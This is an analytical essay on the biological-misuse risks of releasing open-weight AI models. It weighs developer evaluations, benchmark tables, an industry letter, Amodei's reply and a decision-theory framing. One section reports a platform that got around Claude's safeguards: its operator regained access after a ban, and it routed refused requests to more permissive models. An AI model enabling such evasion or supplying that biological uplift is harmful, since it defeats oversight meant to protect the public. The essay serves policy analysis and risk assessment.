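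*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, objects that OpenAI's approach relies on a moving target and on internal frameworks, without external oversight. The moving target is a problem for the fifth premise, because the best rival changes every few months, but the comparison with o3 stays fixed. The complaint about oversight is slightly unfair, since METR and others reviewed the method, though none of them could have stopped the release. Critics can find gaps in OpenAI's argument partly because OpenAI wrote it down. The paper also notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

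### Meta's case for Muse Glimmer

Meta argues that publishing its small model Muse Glimmer is unlikely to enable new threats because larger open-weight models are already better at biology. The table gives four scores from Meta's model card, which Unsloth reproduces, next to the expert baselines that other evaluators have used for the same tests.

| Test | Expert baseline | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 (similar size) | Kimi K3 (much larger) |
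|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 41.5% | 50.6% | 58.9% |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 52.3% | 54.0% | 59.6% |
| Virology troubleshooting | About 22% | 37.0% | 43.5% | 48.0% |
| ProtocolQA | Not comparable | 80.2% | 75.8% | 81.9% |

Glimmer outscores the experts on all three tests that have a usable baseline, so Meta could not have argued that the model knows too little biology. Meta argues mostly from marginal risk, and the scores support that argument fairly well. The support is weakest on the troubleshooting test ProtocolQA, where Glimmer trails Kimi K3 by less than two points. If Meta used about as many questions as OpenAI did, the margin of error on that difference is around 11 points.

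The comparison also leaves out how easy the models are to run. Meta compressed Glimmer to fit on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, and *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes the Glimmer family as designed for laptops. Someone who could not run Kimi K3 at home could run Glimmer there, without renting chips from a company that might notice what they were doing.

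Meta also had some evidence about absolute risk. It ran separate evaluations on the bottlenecks that would deter or limit real attackers, and rated Glimmer's risk on these as "moderate or lower". These evaluations come closer to addressing the right question, but the model card doesn't include the scores.

Meta says Glimmer is not "Frontier AI" under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, a model Meta launched as a hosted service in April 2026. Meta tested Glimmer anyway as a precaution. That was sensible, because being weaker than Muse Spark is reassuring only if Muse Spark is well below the danger threshold. Meta inferred Glimmer's ratings for hacking and loss of control from Muse Spark's, but it tested biology separately and gave no reason on the card. Perhaps it wanted better evidence on biology, or perhaps Muse Spark's biology rating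 was not low enough for Meta to infer Glimmer's from it.

### From a hosted Muse Spark to an open one

The question became more important on 15 October 2026, when Meta published an open version of Muse Spark with 816 billion weights, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model to date.

Meta could not simply reuse its argument for the hosted version. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which sets out the evidence for the hosted launch, includes an account of how Meta keeps the weights secure, and this no longer applies once anyone can download them. Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model* reports that the open version received extra safety training to make it harder to misuse without outside guardrails. Even with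 that training, a good case for releasing this model would need biology results from a version without refusals.

Alexandr Wang of Meta has said that the company generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Meta is keeping a newer model, Muse Wonder, closed. But unlike a fixed threshold for biological danger, a policy of withholding only the best model allows more dangerous releases as the best model improves.

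Mark Zuckerberg also argues on policy grounds that advanced AI should not be concentrated in a few companies and that American restrictions benefit foreign laboratories. Someone could accept both points and still think a particular model is too dangerous to publish. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026) reports a more relevant promise. In the letter he published with Glimmer, Zuckerberg promised to give Meta's independent board authority over the safety criteria for releases. This would be a real check if the board sees the test results before a release and can refuse it.

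Mistral has reportedly committed to the EU's code of practice, which Meta refused to sign. But in July 2025, *Beyond the Binary* said that Mistral provided only a framework for moderating inputs, without further capability testing. Moderating inputs is a system-level safeguard, so it gives no reason to think that the weights are safe. Mistral has since released Large 4, a model with a trillion weights, and the 2025 criticism doesn't cover any testing Mistral did before that release.

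### The July 2026 letter

The industry letter defending open weights had 25 signatories when it appeared on 24 July 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper and more widely available, increase competition, and free customers from depending on one supplier. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified copies are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find and fix faults that a few companies would miss. They conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights or restrict them prematurely.

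The letter doesn't mention biology, and its argument about defenders concerns cyberattacks. To extend that argument to biology, the signatories would need another premise, for example that open models speed up vaccine development and outbreak detection at least as much as they speed up an attack. The usual proxy tests can't support this premise because they measure the capability that might help an attacker, not how much the same model would help public health.

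The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This burden of proof suits risks whose early incidents are small enough for defenders to learn from, but the first biological incident could be a pandemic. The rule is reasonable if a convincing laboratory result counts as a demonstrated harm, but it would take effect too late if only an actual attack counts.

### Amodei's reply

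Dario Amodei replied a few days later on Anthropic's website. The part of his argument that concerns misuse has four steps:

1. Open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.
2. Sufficiently capable models may help people turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons quickly, while defence takes years.
3. Guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to published weights, and nobody can withdraw them.
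4. So all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release.

Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. He thinks stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He welcomes proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He says testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate because it also has an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons.

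The third premise is well supported. The second is a forecast, which Amodei presents as a worry. His example of slow defence is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, and he thinks defence would take several years at best. The 2025 laboratory trial can't settle the attacker's side of the forecast, because it covered only novices using earlier models.

The two documents agree on more than the public dispute suggests. The signatories oppose a prohibition, which Amodei doesn't want either, and they praise evaluation and red-teaming, which he wants to make compulsory. The two sides differ mainly over when testing should happen and whether it should be able to stop a release. As the signatories say, outside researchers can examine published weights very thoroughly, but only after the decision to release them.

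Amodei writes that testing should establish whether open models pose a greater risk, but he doesn't specify which version to test, how much further testers should train it, or what result should prevent release. This is the weakest part of his argument. If the law required testing only the version that still refuses harmful requests, a developer could pass and learn almost nothing about the risk of releasing its weights.

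Critics also question the motives behind such proposals. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published two days before the letter, points out that companies with closed models benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. That suspicion is reasonable, though many of the letter's signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that open models run on.

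The cost of testing is unlikely to keep many serious competitors out, since even the 2025 laboratory trial cost a tiny fraction of what a developer spends to train a leading model. Large companies could gain more from delays to rivals' releases or from influence over the pass mark, so the independence of whoever sets the pass mark matters more than the test's cost.

### What Anthropic's misuse report shows

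Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) seems to support Amodei's point about monitoring. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could be misused. In the first, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed work would aim to make a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some with military connections, covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator regained access within days.

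Anthropic could find the five cases in its disclosure only because the work passed through its own service, so the disclosure doesn't measure how often people misuse open models.

Anthropic's five cases don't show how often Claude is misused, because the company chose its most notable ones. When it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in the five cases intended harm.

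The platform's developer had also built a fallback that sent requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic does not say whether any of those models had open weights. Supporters of openness can fairly cite the fallback as evidence that safeguards on one product don't stop determined users, though it also supports their opponents' argument that permissive models undermine everyone else's safeguards.

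A case from another part of Anthropic's report is better evidence of what a host loses when a model runs elsewhere. A consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, but the platform itself ran on local models. Banning the consultant's account ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not affect the finished platform.

### Trained scientists as the threat

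The biology cases also raise a problem for release tests, because a developer could show that its model gives novices no meaningful help and still know little about what it offers working scientists like those involved. One group probably had access to the virus it was studying. OpenAI defines High in terms of help to novices, and Anthropic designed its classifier to keep novices away from known biological weapons with catastrophic potential. In three of the five cases, the classifier let most or all of the work through because the same research could lead to medicines.

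Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) quotes a similar view from Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama. He wants only trusted researchers to have access to AI tools this capable.

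A developer can't vet everyone who obtains its weights. If Anthropic is right about trusted users, publishing weights with the same biological capabilities can't be safe, whatever the results of a novice trial. That conclusion goes further than Amodei's position in July, when he wanted to base the decision on testing. There is still little evidence for it. In the case involving avian influenza, Anthropic estimated that Claude's help was mainly clerical, partly because the researcher was using its weaker models. The report makes a good case for testing how much models help trained biologists, but it doesn't measure that help.

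### Making demonstrated safety a condition of release

*Beyond the Binary* places the burden of proof on developers, proposing that they release a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate the risks. Its reasons are that nobody can recall released weights, that misuse is hard to observe, and that people may discover a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it. The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore weak evidence that releasing weights is safe.

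The first two premises are hard to dispute, and they justify asking for evidence before release. They don't determine how much evidence is enough, and "credible" can be read in many ways. Judging by the review by Paskov and colleagues, very few recent releases would qualify under a strict reading, so the rule would have blocked the release of many small models that probably pose no threat.

The think tank proposes tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Özcan and colleagues suggest that some weights might in future be available only to verified users for approved purposes, much as researchers get restricted access to medical databases. They also want better defences, including stricter screening of DNA orders. Their proposal still needs a test to place each model in the right tier and somebody with authority to enforce the result.

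Supporters of openness have their own reason to be careful, because one major misuse could turn public opinion against open models altogether. A developer that values openness might therefore withhold a model whose safety is in doubt to protect later releases, even if it expected the model's benefits to exceed its harms.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, considers how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the earlier work on open-weight risk management, wrote it with three co-authors. A scenario can't establish how likely an attack is, even if each step is plausible. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions. Most arguments about release would benefit from predictions like these, because developers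 can always describe an uneventful year as proof of safety while critics call it luck.

### The argument that the evidence is too weak

People who oppose restrictions can fairly say that the evidence on biological risk is weak. Written tests leave out most of the work of making a weapon, the largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices, and much of the alarming evidence comes from companies that sell closed models.

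These facts justify unrestricted release only if anyone who wants a restriction must first prove the danger. Otherwise, weak evidence does not settle whether to restrict release, as the US agency NTIA concluded in 2024.

Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, adds in its analysis of Amodei's proposals that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't prevent sophisticated actors from getting advanced capabilities. It wants regulation to focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls, not on openness alone. The point about sophisticated actors is plausible, as the operator who returned to Claude within days shows. But one of the main fears about AI and biology is that a model will make unsophisticated people more capable, so a restriction that stops only those people could still prevent most of the added harm.

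### Where better tests would end the disagreement

Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers could investigate. A laboratory trial could measure how much current models help novices, and a similar trial with trained biologists would cover the group discussed in Anthropic's report. Whether biology favours the attacker is harder to establish, because it depends on vaccines, surveillance and DNA screening as well as on models.

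Other disputes would survive perfect agreement about the facts. Suppose that publishing a model brings a benefit B, and that if the model is dangerous, publishing it also does harm H. Leaving aside the value of waiting, release is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is below

B / H.

If the benefit of release is 10 and the possible harm is 200, release is worthwhile only when the probability of that harm is below 5%. Suppose the test results are consistent with a probability anywhere between 1% and 8%. Two people who accept those results and value openness equally can still disagree about release because they place the burden of proof differently. Someone who places it on the developer will use 8% and withhold the weights, while someone who places it on those who want restrictions will use 1% and publish them.

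If both valued openness at 20, the limit would be 10% and both would publish. If both valued it at 1, the limit would be 0.5% and both would withhold. The burden of proof therefore affects the decision only when the limit falls inside the range the tests leave open. Better tests could narrow that range to between 3% and 4%, and both would then publish under the original limit of 5%.

Better tests would not make a person who values openness at 4 agree with one who values it at 20. The first accepts a risk of up to 2% and the second up to 10%, so the first would still withhold the weights and the second would still publish them. The letter and Amodei's reply both describe benefits and harms, but neither gives a level of risk that would outweigh the benefits.
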